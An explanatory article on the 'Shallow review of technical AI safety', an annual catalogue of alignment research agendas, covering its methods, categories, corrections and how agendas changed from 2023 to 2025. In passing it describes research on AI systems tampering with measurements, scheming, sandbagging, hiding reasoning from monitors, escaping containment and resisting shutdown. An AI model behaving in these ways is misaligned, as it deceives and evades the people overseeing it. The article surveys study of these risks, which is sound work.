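# The "Shallow review of technical AI safety": an annual catalogue of alignment research agendas, 2023 to 2025

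## What the review is and how the first edition was made in 2023

The "Shallow review" is an annual survey of research into making artificial intelligence safe. It is published on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research first appears, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for specialists. Each edition is a long list of the lines of research active at the time, with notes on what each is for, who works on it, what it has produced lately and who has criticised it. The authors call the review "shallow" as a warning to readers, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* explains that they were not specialists in almost all of the material and had spent about an hour on each entry.

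Three editions have appeared so far. Gavin Leech, who posts as technicalities, and Stag Lynn published the first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, on 27 November 2023. The second followed on 29 December 2024 and added Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and a contributor who posts as jordine as authors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* came out on 17 December 2025, and its authors include Tomáš Gavenčiak and lenz, an independent AI governance researcher in Manila.

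Arb Research, a consultancy that Leech and Misha Yagudin founded in 2021, according to the EA Forum, produces the series. Leech wrote the first edition without funding. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant for an update, and the same grantmaker, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2025 edition. Leech's *Academic CV* lists the series as ongoing work, next to a similar annual review of scientific breakthroughs.

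### Some basic terms

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* defines technical AI safety as technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. The review mostly leaves out AI governance, which is work on laws, standards, company policy and the politics around them rather than on the systems themselves. Alignment is narrower than safety and means getting a system to pursue the aims that people want it to pursue. Leech had planned to list only alignment research, until people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work going on.

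Two kinds of research, evals and interpretability, come up throughout. Evals test what a trained model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can carry out a long task without help. Evaluators can work from the model's answers. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside the network that produce those answers, to learn what the model is computing.

Each entry in the review is a research agenda. The review's *Methodology* page, written for the 2025 edition, describes an agenda as something that spans many papers and organisations. The people in it may share a method, an aim, or just the same leaders. Some agendas are tightly organised programmes inside one company, while others have no leader and include people who may not think of themselves as sharing an agenda.

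Each agenda should have a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work would make AI safer. These can be very short. In 2023 Redwood Research, a safety organisation, was studying measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates the readings people use to check its work so that the results look good when they aren't. The theory of change listed for this work is to find out when tampering occurs and then build models that don't do it.

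### The problem, and the earlier maps

Leech reasoned that nobody can allocate money and people sensibly across a field without knowing where they are now. Most existing maps of alignment research were too old to help. He also wrote that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that what people learned about each other's projects did not accumulate. Researchers had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, or of which projects their colleagues had abandoned or continued under a new name.

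Leech therefore built an index for readers who wonder what became of an idea from a conference, want to know who else works on a surprising result they have just read about, or want a rough headcount. He called the document "unreadably long" and meant people to search it.

A writer known as Larks used to produce a yearly *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* to direct donations. Leech called these "the late Larks reviews" and wrote that donations were not his own primary aim, although he recommended four funders and programmes to readers with money to give.

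The nearest predecessor was a 2022 post by Thomas and Eli, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They spent about 75 hours on it, and Thomas wrote about 85% of the text. Its summary table has 24 rows, most of them for an organisation or a named researcher, with columns for the problem, the approach and the number of staff. They also gave their opinion of nearly everything they covered. Thomas wrote that Anthropic's work on making a language model more helpful, honest and harmless did not tackle what he saw as the core problems. He thought there was about a 95% chance that deep learning would scale to human-level AI, and he thought less of approaches that depended on some other technology.

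Leech and Lynn sorted the agendas mainly by type of work, so one organisation can appear in several places. The list still partly follows the older format, as many entries are named after a single organisation and the last part is arranged by laboratory instead of topic. Leech and Lynn linked to other people's critiques instead of grading each agenda.

Leech gave his own views in a short editorial at the top. He suspected, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out a network's algorithms from its parts) already had enough people. The big laboratories seemed to him to be betting everything on scalable oversight, or helping humans to supervise models whose work they can't easily judge. He wrote that this bet depended on there being no huge jumps in capability. He thought the field's real plan was to throw together a dozen techniques that work on weaker systems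 and hope that this would be enough.

### How Leech and Lynn chose what to list

The first edition included any agenda that Leech had heard of and that at least one person had recently been working on. He said the list was probably a couple of months behind because he didn't go to parties.

He excluded governance and advocacy because he thought such work gets attention anyway. He kept one heading for evals that lay the groundwork for regulation, to separate them from evals that test for dangerous capabilities. He also left out secret work and did not seek out the notable amount of relevant research by academics and ordinary labs who don't describe their work as alignment. The list therefore reflects a community as much as a subject. Someone doing useful research on robustness, for example, would have little chance of appearing if they worked outside LessWrong and neighbouring communities.

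The authors based the entries on public documents, or on private correspondence where they could get it. They thanked 26 people for comments, at least a dozen of whom also appear in the review as researchers or organisers. Their involvement gave some protection against gross misdescription, but it may also have made the descriptions kinder. Leech warned that no one, including the authors, had read all of the material, and that the post probably still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. He encouraged readers to complain about errors.

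He also declared his conflicts of interest. He often worked with two research groups, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) and PIBBSS, and had worked with Team Shard, a group that studies how values form inside a trained model. Lightspeed, a grant programme he recommended to donors, had given Arb an open-ended grant. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had once bought him a burrito. In the copy he posted on the EA Forum, Leech also disclosed an application to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant to support the document.

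Some of these ties are to work included in the list. ACS has two entries, and Leech co-wrote the group's announcement in 2022. In September 2023 he coauthored a paper with Team Shard's Alex Turner on steering language models by altering their internal activations, and that method also has two entries. The entry on shard theory calls its output for the year "really solid empirical stuff". Such praise is rare in the list, though none of this shows that the entries are wrong.

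### The categories and the entry template

The 2023 list has five parts. The entry counts in the table come from the headings of the LessWrong version, and the question marks are Leech's.

| Part | What the work tries to do | Entries | Examples, with estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | Find out how trained models behave, what they compute and how they learned it | 11 | Rebuilding a network's algorithms circuit by circuit (80?) |
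| Control the thing | Affect a model's behaviour in predictable ways | 14 | Training on human feedback and its relatives (about 1,000); Redwood's tests of deployment plans (10?) |
| Make AI solve it | Use models to help with alignment | 6 | OpenAI's Superalignment team (30?) |
| Theory | Work out what needs working out, then do it | 18 | Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a formal theory of agents (2) |
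| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Make many bets at once | 6 | Anthropic (60?); Google DeepMind's alignment team (about 40) |

The number of entries in a part is a poor guide to how many people work on it. Theory has the most entries, but the sixteen with staff estimates total only about 70 full-time equivalents (FTEs), the review's unit for headcount. The single entry on training with human feedback has more than ten times as many, though Leech remarked that it was not really an agenda, only a part of other agendas. Adding up the whole list would also count some people and budgets more than once. For example, Redwood's $5.3 million for the year appears under two agendas, each time with a note that it covers the whole organisation.

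A full entry has nine fields: a one-sentence summary, the theory of change, some names, the estimated number of FTEs, some outputs from 2023, critiques, funders, a line of five criteria, and financial resources. The review uses question marks for unknown information, and there are many of them.

The five criteria come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who proposed them for judging projects that might build very powerful AI. They are trustworthy command, closure (the ability to keep results private), operational security, commitment to the common good, and an alignment mindset. Leech listed all five in nearly every entry but scored none of them. He called this "Chekhov's evaluation", after the gun that hangs on the wall in the first act of a play. He said he wanted to remind readers how little people in the field often know about each other, not to criticize anyone.

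### One entry in full: Timaeus

Timaeus is a research group that studies how abilities form in a neural network during training. Leech and Lynn placed it in the first part of the list, under a heading for work on how a model learned what it knows.

According to the summary field, the aim is to build tools to detect, locate and interpret phase transitions. The term comes from physics, where water freezing is the usual example. In a network it means a fairly abrupt change in structure, either during training or while the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The group drew on statistical physics, developmental biology and singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics for models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Standard theory handles such models badly.

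The theory of change is roughly that structure forming in a network can leave readable traces, which researchers could use to work out where the structure sits and how the network implements it. Eventually, they could automate the process and apply it to large models. The group also wanted to catch deceptiveness and other dangerous capabilities or values as early as possible, because by the end of training it may be hopeless to intervene.

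The entry names Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, and estimates 10 full-time-equivalent staff. For 2023 outputs, it lists one piece of work on dynamical phase transitions and another on degeneracy in singular models, and refers to Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. It lists three critiques, one by the agenda's own people and the others by Ege and Skalse. The funder is Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, and the resources listed are $145,000. The five criteria are marked with a question mark, as usual.

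The $145,000 is hard to reconcile with the estimate of ten full-time staff, because it comes to $14,500 each, less than a year's pay for a researcher. The funding figure probably covers only money that could be traced to a particular funder, while the headcount includes people with salaries from elsewhere. The entry has no note on this. Dividing funding by headcount to find the cost of a researcher would give a meaningless answer, in this entry and in others.

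### Corrections from the comments

Readers responded to the invitation to complain, and their comments give some idea of how large the errors were. The list had given the learning-theoretic agenda "3-6" full-time staff. A commenter from the agenda replied that it had about two, plus another major contributor, and that the list had omitted two funders. The entry now gives 2 full-time equivalents and includes the extra funders. For an agenda on causal models of agents, a commenter on the EA Forum suggested 4 to 8 people, depending on how one counts PhD students' part-time work, and Leech adopted that range.

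The review listed Victor Levoso's one-person interpretability project as having a grant from Lightspeed, shown as $86,000 in the EA Forum copy. Levoso wrote on LessWrong that he had received no grant and that Lightspeed had turned him down. Leech said he had heard that another funder, whose software Lightspeed was using, had published the recommendations too early. About a week later, Levoso reported that Lightspeed had emailed to promise him a grant after all, because the donor Jaan Tallinn had put in more money, though the amount could still change. The entry no longer appears in the LessWrong version but remains in the EA Forum copy.

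Some corrections concerned the work people did rather than how many people were doing it. A former trainee of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that manual reverse engineering of networks was still an active direction, and Leech added a note that it was "alive and well". Another researcher complained about the biology section of *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion post that Leech and Lynn had published the same day. It suggested that people like him might be collecting training labels from brain data, which he had never done. Leech promised a proper section in the main post, but the sentence in the appendix stayed the same.

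All of these corrections depended on somebody noticing a mistake. The people whose work an entry described were well placed to do that, if they read LessWrong and chose to reply. The review kept its first estimate when they didn't reply.

### The graveyard, and a question for 2028

The appendices include a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed to be dead, though about half of its seventeen entries point to work that was still active. Impact measures, which were meant to stop an AI system from causing large side effects, had become "power aversion". Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, was "now called Critiques and ERO". Tool AI, an old proposal for systems that answer to a user and don't act on their own, had more or less turned into language models with a particular interface. A few entries, such as logical inductors and quantilizers, list no successor.

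Renaming caused confusion even in the review itself. One commenter was surprised to find no mention of iterated amplification, a proposal for building up a trustworthy overseer in stages. The review had listed it in the graveyard by its initials, with an arrow to recursive reward modelling. Leech spelled the name out, and the commenter replied that the arrow was misleading because the two were separate proposals for the same problem.

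When Leech entered the field, about five years before the post, people warned him that it was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers did not yet agree on their problems or methods. He wrote that they were right, because the live agendas had since "changed completely". In a footnote he allowed an exception for headings as vague as "ontology identification", the question of how an AI system's concepts map onto ours. Whether the rest of the claim holds depends on what counts as a new agenda. For instance, the review puts debate in its graveyard, but its live list describes a joint project at Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0".

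In the same footnote, Leech planned to check in 2028 whether the turnover had been total again. He suspected that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around this time. He wrote "See you in 5 years," but published the next edition thirteen months later.

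## How the method and the categories changed in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 edition started from the 2023 list, moved agendas with no public work that year into a separate section, and put those known to be inactive in the graveyard. To find new entries, the team collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by novelty and karma, the forum's voting score. They also searched machine-learning conferences and arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, for work that never appears on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Leech had mostly passed over such work in 2023.

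The authors decided what to include by "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them. They spent about an hour on each entry and thanked 14 people for comments on the draft. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also called an agenda "an odd unit", because a list of agendas leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto to summarise.

The new edition started from the old list but left out at least one active agenda. Steven Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, hoping to build something similar into AI. His 2023 entry was missing from the new edition, and the authors restored it after he mentioned this in the comments.

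### Three new tags

The 2024 review dropped Yudkowsky's five unscored criteria. Its authors wrote that they had made their point and that the criteria were "clutter". Most entries instead got three tags, which were the authors' best guesses.

One tag lists the problems that an agenda would help with if it succeeded. These "orthodox alignment problems" come from a 2023 post by the researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad). The series now has its own website, where the page *Orthodox Problems* (2025) explains all thirteen and counts the 2025 agendas under each. An agenda can have several. In the table, a pivotal process is one sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.

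| | Problem | What it means | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value is fragile and hard to specify | Human values are complicated, and a small mistake in stating them could be disastrous | 24 |
| 2 | Corrigibility is anti-natural | A system with a goal has reason to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| 3 | Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Preventing a catastrophe might itself take dangerous AI | 1 |
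| 4 | Goals misgeneralize out of distribution | Goals learned in training may produce unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| 5 | Instrumental convergence | Almost any final goal gives an advanced agent reason to protect itself and acquire resources | 8 |
| 6 | Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | People may be unable to check a plan that would work | 0 |
| 7 | Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | A clever enough system could deceive the people overseeing it | 26 |
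| 8 | Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | It could exploit flaws in the programs that monitor it | 13 |
| 9 | Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake | The gap in intelligence may rule out real negotiation over values | 3 |
| 10 | Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe | Humans do harm too | 3 |
| 11 | Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | Competition may put unsafe systems into use too early | 3 |
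| 12 | A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself | A contained system could escape, for example by hiding messages in its output or tricking people by email | 8 |
| 13 | Fair, sane pivotal processes | The transition to powerful AI should not concentrate power unfairly | 4 |

The 2024 review described problems 3, 6, 11 and 13 as largely outside its scope, so their low numbers do not show that the field neglects them. It left out problem 6 entirely and warned that the tags for the other three had large error bars.

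"Orthodox" also refers to one school of thought about AI risk, and not everyone on the list belongs to it. Instead of a problem number, the 2024 entry on iterative alignment (the review's name for adjusting models by optimising their outputs) has a note that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing".

The target case is how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter. The authors adapted it from a grid by Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, and it has three values:

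- In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is an honest guide to what it is doing, and training on human text gives it roughly human values. Deception is hard for a model that has had no practice at it, and the frightening capabilities arrive later than alignment does.
- In the worst case, models commonly seek power and can fake good behaviour from the first attempt. They may hide messages in ordinary text or manipulate their own training.
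- The pessimistic case is anything in between.

These names are easy to misread because "pessimistic" is the middle value. Ngo called the optimistic case "average", and many of the 2025 entries use that word, although that edition's method notes still use "optimistic". A reader who takes "average" to mean the middle of the scale will place those agendas one step too far towards the pessimistic end.

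The last tag, broad approach, also comes from Ngo and describes the kind of work an agenda mainly involves. Engineering means trying things and adjusting based on the outputs. Behavioural work studies how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, while cognitive work studies the algorithms that connect them. The review added a fourth value, maths and philosophy, for work that supplies concepts to the other three.

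The 2024 Timaeus entry shows how the tags work. It lists problem 4, a pessimistic target case and a cognitive approach, which seem to follow from the group's work. Problem 4 fits because the group wants to catch bad goals or deceptiveness as they form, which is a worry about what a model has really learned. The approach is cognitive because the group studies the inside of the network. The target case is pessimistic because the work would be of little use if models turned out well, though it does not assume a model that can already subvert its own training.

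Other tags were less reliable. Alex Altair, who works on mathematical definitions of agency, wrote in the comments that his entry should not be tagged with problem 9 and was "definitely not worst-case". The authors changed both tags. His entry now has no problem number and includes his explanation that the work is meant to clarify the problems so that others can solve or avoid them.

### Money, miscellany and a branch with one entry

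The 2024 edition had a field for publicly announced funding in 2023 and 2024, meant to let funders see quickly what others had already paid for, "but this proves to be hard", the review states. The figures support this. Redwood Research's work on control, which tests whether people could safely use a model that was trying to subvert them, is listed with $6,398,000. The entry on assistance games, in which an AI system has to learn what a person wants, lists "more than $1,500", although it names four funders and at least ten staff. Anthropic is listed with $4 billion and a note that the share spent on safety is unknown. For many agendas inside large companies, the field is blank or contains a guess such as "Millions?".

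Timaeus has $700,050, compared with $145,000 the year before. The newer figure covers two years and may include the older grant, so the increase may not reflect rapid growth.

The "Shallow review" also added a top-level branch called "Safety by design", described as figuring out how to avoid using deep learning. Its only entry was on the company Conjecture, which planned to build large systems out of "cognitive programs", with a training procedure that would let people follow what the model had and hadn't learned at each step. The branch also included a pointer to a related agenda on AI systems that come with safety proofs, which was listed in the control category.

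This was a symptom of a wider problem with the list, which is a tree that puts each agenda on a single branch. The review says that much of the "juiciest" work had ended up under "Miscellaneous", and that either the categories were wrong or a tree was the wrong structure. It had no general branch for alignment, and a footnote explains that a lot of interpretability research is really aimed at changing or controlling models. Such work could always go under either a branch for understanding models or one for controlling them.

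### How the authors collected the 2025 links

For the third edition, the authors roughly doubled the time spent on each entry, to two hours, and set a fixed window from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. They also changed how they searched. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* describes the process in some detail.

The "Shallow review" gathered links during the year and again when the project began. It took all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (some academics' term for much the same subject) in the title or abstract. It also took all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and every LessWrong post under the heading "AI". The remaining links came from reading lists kept by other people in the field, conference pages and a year of Twitter. The search for "alignment" also returned papers on indexing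 sequences, which had to be removed.

This search was much broader than the one in 2024, but it still favoured people the authors already knew. It would find a well-known researcher's paper whatever its wording, but it would find an unknown academic's paper on the inner workings of a neural network only if the paper used one of the three search terms or was mentioned on somebody's list.

After collecting about 300 links by hand, the authors decided this was too slow. They wrote software to fetch pages and used a language model to extract details such as titles, discard irrelevant links and suggest a research agenda for each remaining one. The pool grew to more than 3,000 candidates.

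The authors found that the filter had "systematic omissions", so they manually reviewed and reclassified the links it had kept. This review could not recover papers that the model had wrongly discarded. However, they had set the filter to discard links cautiously, which limits the number of such errors, and they also added many links by hand, which may have recovered some of the missing papers.

They also tried to have software derive the categories from the papers, but wrote that the results "weren't very good". They drafted the categories themselves from the previous year's list, their own knowledge and the first batch of papers. Then they divided about 70 agendas among the team, splitting and merging some as they worked.

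The authors searched separately for critiques by following links between LessWrong posts, looking up citations in Google Scholar and searching by hand. They thought their coverage was still "likely severely lacking", partly because technical critiques are rare. An agenda may therefore have many critics even if its entry lists no critiques.

The authors had ten friends in AI safety review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts closest to their own work. They did not report how many replied, but they thanked 34 people by name. Leech's editorial, which had opened the earlier editions, had grown to about 6,000 words, and he posted it separately.

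The number of links left after this process is not quite clear. The review gives it as about 800 in two places and about 700 in another, and gives the size of the raw pool as more than 2,000, more than 3,000, and 3,300. Some of these differences may come from counting at different stages, but they make comparisons with earlier editions rough. The lists also contain repeats. A paper by Miles Wang and colleagues on "persona features", internal patterns that affect a model's character, appears under four headings. The entry for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, gives a total of 57 outputs but lists at least two of them twice.

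Two hours spread over the 57 red-teaming outputs would allow only about two minutes for each. The "Shallow review" acknowledged this, describing part of the work as "skimming papers, staring at long lists".

### From control and understanding to black box and white box

The table compares the top-level categories of the three editions. The rows match only roughly because the authors moved many agendas individually.

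| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety; Evals |
| Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| | Safety by design | Safety by construction |
| Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
| Theory | Theory | Theory; Multi-agent first |
| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Labs |

In the first two editions, the main division was by purpose, according to whether researchers were trying to understand a model or control it. The 2025 edition divides the work by what researchers examine. Black-box safety deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box safety with its internals. This makes some work easier to classify. In 2024, altering a model's internal activations to change what it does came under control, while most other work on internals came under understanding. In 2025, both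 come under white-box safety.

Some research does not fit neatly into the new division between black-box and white-box safety. The "Shallow review" classifies unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as black-box but describes it as a mixture of both kinds. Another black-box entry covers steering a model through its internal representations. Lie detectors are classified as white-box, though some of them use only a model's answers. The review acknowledges that its white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean".

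The authors made evals a top-level section because, they wrote, there were so many. It has twelve entries, including tests for deception, self-replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. "Multi-agent first" collects work on future interactions among many AI systems and people. Most of this work had been a small part of theory.

"Safety by construction" replaced the branch that held only Conjecture. Arb Research described it as a category for approaches that try to give assurances about a system's outputs and still work at scale. It contains systems with formal guarantees, "Scientist AI" (a proposal for models that predict and explain but don't pursue goals), and Byrnes's work on brain-like AI. Conjecture moved to a list of organisations with no public technical safety output that year.

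The 2025 "Shallow review" also names agendas differently, in a way it calls "less charisma-based and more about solution type". In 2024, for example, Timaeus was listed under its own name. In 2025 the same line of work is listed as "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", a heading that can include anyone else who studies how abilities form in training. This makes it easier to compare methods, but harder to look up an organisation. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had its own entry in 2024, but in 2025 its work was spread over several headings.

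The large companies are the exception, with a new "Labs" section that profiles OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta and covers their safety teams, risk policies and critics. A table at the top gives the estimated share of each company's staff who work on safety, which ranges from under 5% to under 1%, and what each company's leaders have said about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

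### The end of the funding figures, and who paid for the review

The review stopped collating public funding figures in 2025. It gives no reason, but the authors had already found the job hard, and many of the 2024 figures were of little use. The new edition also no longer lists helping funders among its purposes. Most entries still name funders, and a few give amounts, such as "more than $1 million" for emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely.

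Leech's first edition was unpaid, but donors on Manifund helped pay for the second. The authors also thanked Open Philanthropy for "top-up funding", probably its $5,000 grant.

The grantmaker, renamed Coefficient Giving by the time it paid for the third edition, also funds many of the agendas on the list, including work on unlearning and emergent misalignment. It therefore has an interest in which agendas the authors include and how they describe them. The authors don't grade agendas, so there is no ranking for a funder to influence.

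### Invented titles

Soon after the 2025 edition came out, a commenter from AE Studio reported errors in the entry on the company's work, "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach". The three outputs it listed linked to real work by the company, but their titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", did not exist. The entry also listed a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a placeholder link containing the words "example-critique". The commenter thought a language model had made these up and nobody had caught it, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

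Another reader asked how much of the post was written with AI. The authors replied that they had written the review entirely themselves and referred to their method notes. According to those notes, they gave language models only one simple task at a time, such as extracting details from links or, later, final formatting, and closely watched and reviewed the results.

Both accounts can be partly true. People may have written the summaries while software filled in titles and authors. The 2025 format made such errors more likely, because the review now listed a full title and usually an author for each output, whereas in 2024 it had often used short labels such as "Phishing" or "Sabotage". But extraction can't explain the critique, because there was no page to copy it from. Something generated that line, and the close review missed it.

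The authors have since corrected the entry. It now lists the three papers that the commenter supplied, including *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, and the critiques field is empty. The website's page on *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* also lists that paper as its first output.

At least one other entry still has errors. The entry "Synthetic data for alignment" credits a paper on inoculation prompting to Said Boulite and colleagues. (The method is to ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training, so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general.) Elsewhere, the review credits the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The website's page on *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists eleven authors, with Wichers first and no Boulite. The synthetic-data entry also credits *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to Haotian Jiang and colleagues,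 although another entry credits work of nearly the same name to Jiaxin Wen. The synthetic-data entry's own list of researchers includes Wichers and Wen but not Boulite or Jiang.

These mistakes are easier to find than those in earlier editions. The review links to a public GitHub repository of its code and data, including the 3,300 candidate links. Anyone can compare the candidates with the published list to see what the authors and their software left out. Checking a title or a credit is even easier and usually takes only a click on the link.

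## Which research agendas grew, faded or were renamed between editions

Readers can follow an agenda through the three lists, but the lists don't all give the same kinds of figures. Most entries from 2023 and 2024 give an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs) and link to a few outputs. In 2025 the authors also counted the outputs in each entry and gave most FTE estimates as wide ranges. The table covers eight lines of work, with figures from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The question marks are the authors' own.

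| Line of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evals | About 63 FTEs | 100+ FTEs | Twelve entries, 183 outputs |
| Oversight of a model's written reasoning | FTEs unknown | 1 FTE | 10–100 FTEs, 17 outputs |
| Automated alignment research | 30? FTEs | 10–50 FTEs | No entry of that name |
| Developmental interpretability | 10 FTEs | 10+? FTEs | 10–50 FTEs, 14 outputs |
| Control | 10? FTEs | 9 FTEs | 5–50 FTEs, 22 outputs |
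| Iterative alignment | About 1,000 FTEs | 1,000+ FTEs | Over 500 FTEs "in some sense" |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 FTEs | 3 FTEs | 6 outputs |
| Steven Byrnes's work on social instincts | 1 FTE | 1 FTE | 6 outputs |

### Evals

The 2023 figure consists of 13 full-time equivalents at ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR, and about 50 elsewhere. The 2024 estimate was over 100. Neither figure includes red-teaming, which had a separate entry in both editions.

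*Evals* (2025), a page on the series' website, lists paper counts for the twelve evals entries of 2025, which add up to 183. Red-teaming has 57, capability evals 34 and a miscellaneous entry 20. At most 180 are different works, because the red-teaming list has two repeats and shares a paper on shutdown resistance with the miscellaneous entry. Some of the items aren't tests, such as a grantmaker's post in the red-teaming list about the research it would like to fund.

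Part of the increase from one main entry to twelve came from splitting up the original entry. The 2024 entry already linked to work on scheming (secretly pursuing a goal that people did not intend), sandbagging and models' awareness of their own situation. In 2025 these topics have their own entries, with 7, 9 and 11 outputs respectively. The headcounts are better evidence than the number of entries that the work grew, though they stop in 2024 and the second is only a lower bound.

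Meanwhile the authors moved "Science of Evals", an effort to put such testing on a sounder footing, to the 2025 graveyard.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The 2023 edition lists an Anthropic agenda called "externalised reasoning oversight". The plan was to train models to print their actual reasoning in English so that overseers could read it. Developers would penalise dangerous-seeming reasoning during training or discard models that engaged in it. The 2024 edition lists this agenda among those with no public output that year.

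The same edition has a new entry, with one FTE, for a related proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. One model would do the reasoning, a paraphraser would reword it so it couldn't carry hidden messages, and another model would write the answer. Nobody would train the reasoning to look good, which would leave the model with less incentive to hide anything in it.

By 2025 the review had an entry for "Chain of thought monitoring", with 17 outputs and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The timing fits, since in September 2024 developers began to release models trained to reason at length, which gave researchers much more reasoning to read.

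The advice to developers also reversed. The 2023 plan included punishing bad reasoning. According to the 2025 entry, monitoring works only if the reasoning stays faithful and does not become "obfuscated under optimization pressure". A model penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry it out without writing it down.

Much of the research tests whether monitoring can work at all. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, appears in the entry as both an output and a critique.

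By January 2026, chain-of-thought monitoring had industry backing but no agreed way to measure how far people can monitor a model's reasoning. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, describes monitoring as a significant opportunity that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate. The Forum recommends more research, standards for this measurement, and using the results in decisions about development and release.

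### What happened to Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to align an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The 2023 entry lists about $100 million of computing power for the team, described as 20% of what OpenAI had secured.

The 2024 review listed "the name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'" in its graveyard but kept a live entry for the work, now called "Automated Alignment Research", with 10–50 FTEs. When a commenter asked whether the whole team had gone, and not just the name, one of the authors replied that some of the same people seemed to be continuing the work.

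The commenter had read press reports that the team had dissolved and its central figures had left, and had seen no new work from OpenAI towards an automated researcher. They also mentioned a claim by Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, that OpenAI had not been meeting its public commitments on computing power before the team dissolved. If Leike was right, the $100 million in the 2023 entry included money that had been promised but not spent.

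The author thought OpenAI's Alignment Science group was doing relevant follow-up work, but said the main point was that others in the field were still pursuing the agenda. The commenter agreed with that.

The 2025 profile of OpenAI says "No named successor to Superalignment". It lists no public alignment agenda for the company, only the personal views of Boaz Barak, a researcher there. Some of Superalignment's methods have their own entries in the 2025 edition. The entry for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, lists four outputs. The 2024 entry for this method named Leike and Collin Burns, whom the 2023 edition had listed under Superalignment.

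Debate, which was in the 2023 graveyard, has six outputs in 2025 under its original name.

### Agendas that outlived a name

Timaeus, the developmental interpretability group, had more funding listed in 2024 than in 2023, but its estimated headcount stayed at about ten.

By then, Timaeus had reported that small language models pass through distinct stages during training. The researchers tracked these stages with the local learning coefficient, roughly a measure of how complex the network's current solution is. They found boundaries between stages that did not show up in the loss, the usual measure of a model's errors. The stages matched particular patterns in the data, such as which word tends to follow another.

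The broader 2025 entry, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, lists only Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, but its outputs come from several groups. Hoogland or his colleagues Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden wrote or co-wrote five of them. The new estimate of 10–50 FTEs is therefore weak evidence of whether Timaeus grew. The target case moved from pessimistic to worst case, although the theory of change is nearly the same.

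The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, had the best-known team working on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. The 2024 edition puts the team in the graveyard, notes that some of its members still work on alignment elsewhere, and describes MIRI as a policy organisation. Work on the subject continued, and the 2025 list has an entry for agent foundations with ten outputs, out of 65 across the nine entries in its theory section.

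Two much smaller agendas, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and Byrnes's work on social instincts, have lasted through all three editions. Each depends on a handful of people at most. Their survival is early evidence on Leech's question of whether any of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028.

### New agendas in 2025

The new entries include emergent misalignment (17 outputs), character training (13), inoculation prompting (4) and a group of six entries on multiple AI systems (62 in total).

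Researchers studying emergent misalignment hope to predict and prevent cases where one narrow bad behaviour leads to others, such as deception or resistance to shutdown. They also want to strengthen whatever links good behaviours together inside the model. One possible defence is inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training, because the model may then learn only that it was following instructions.

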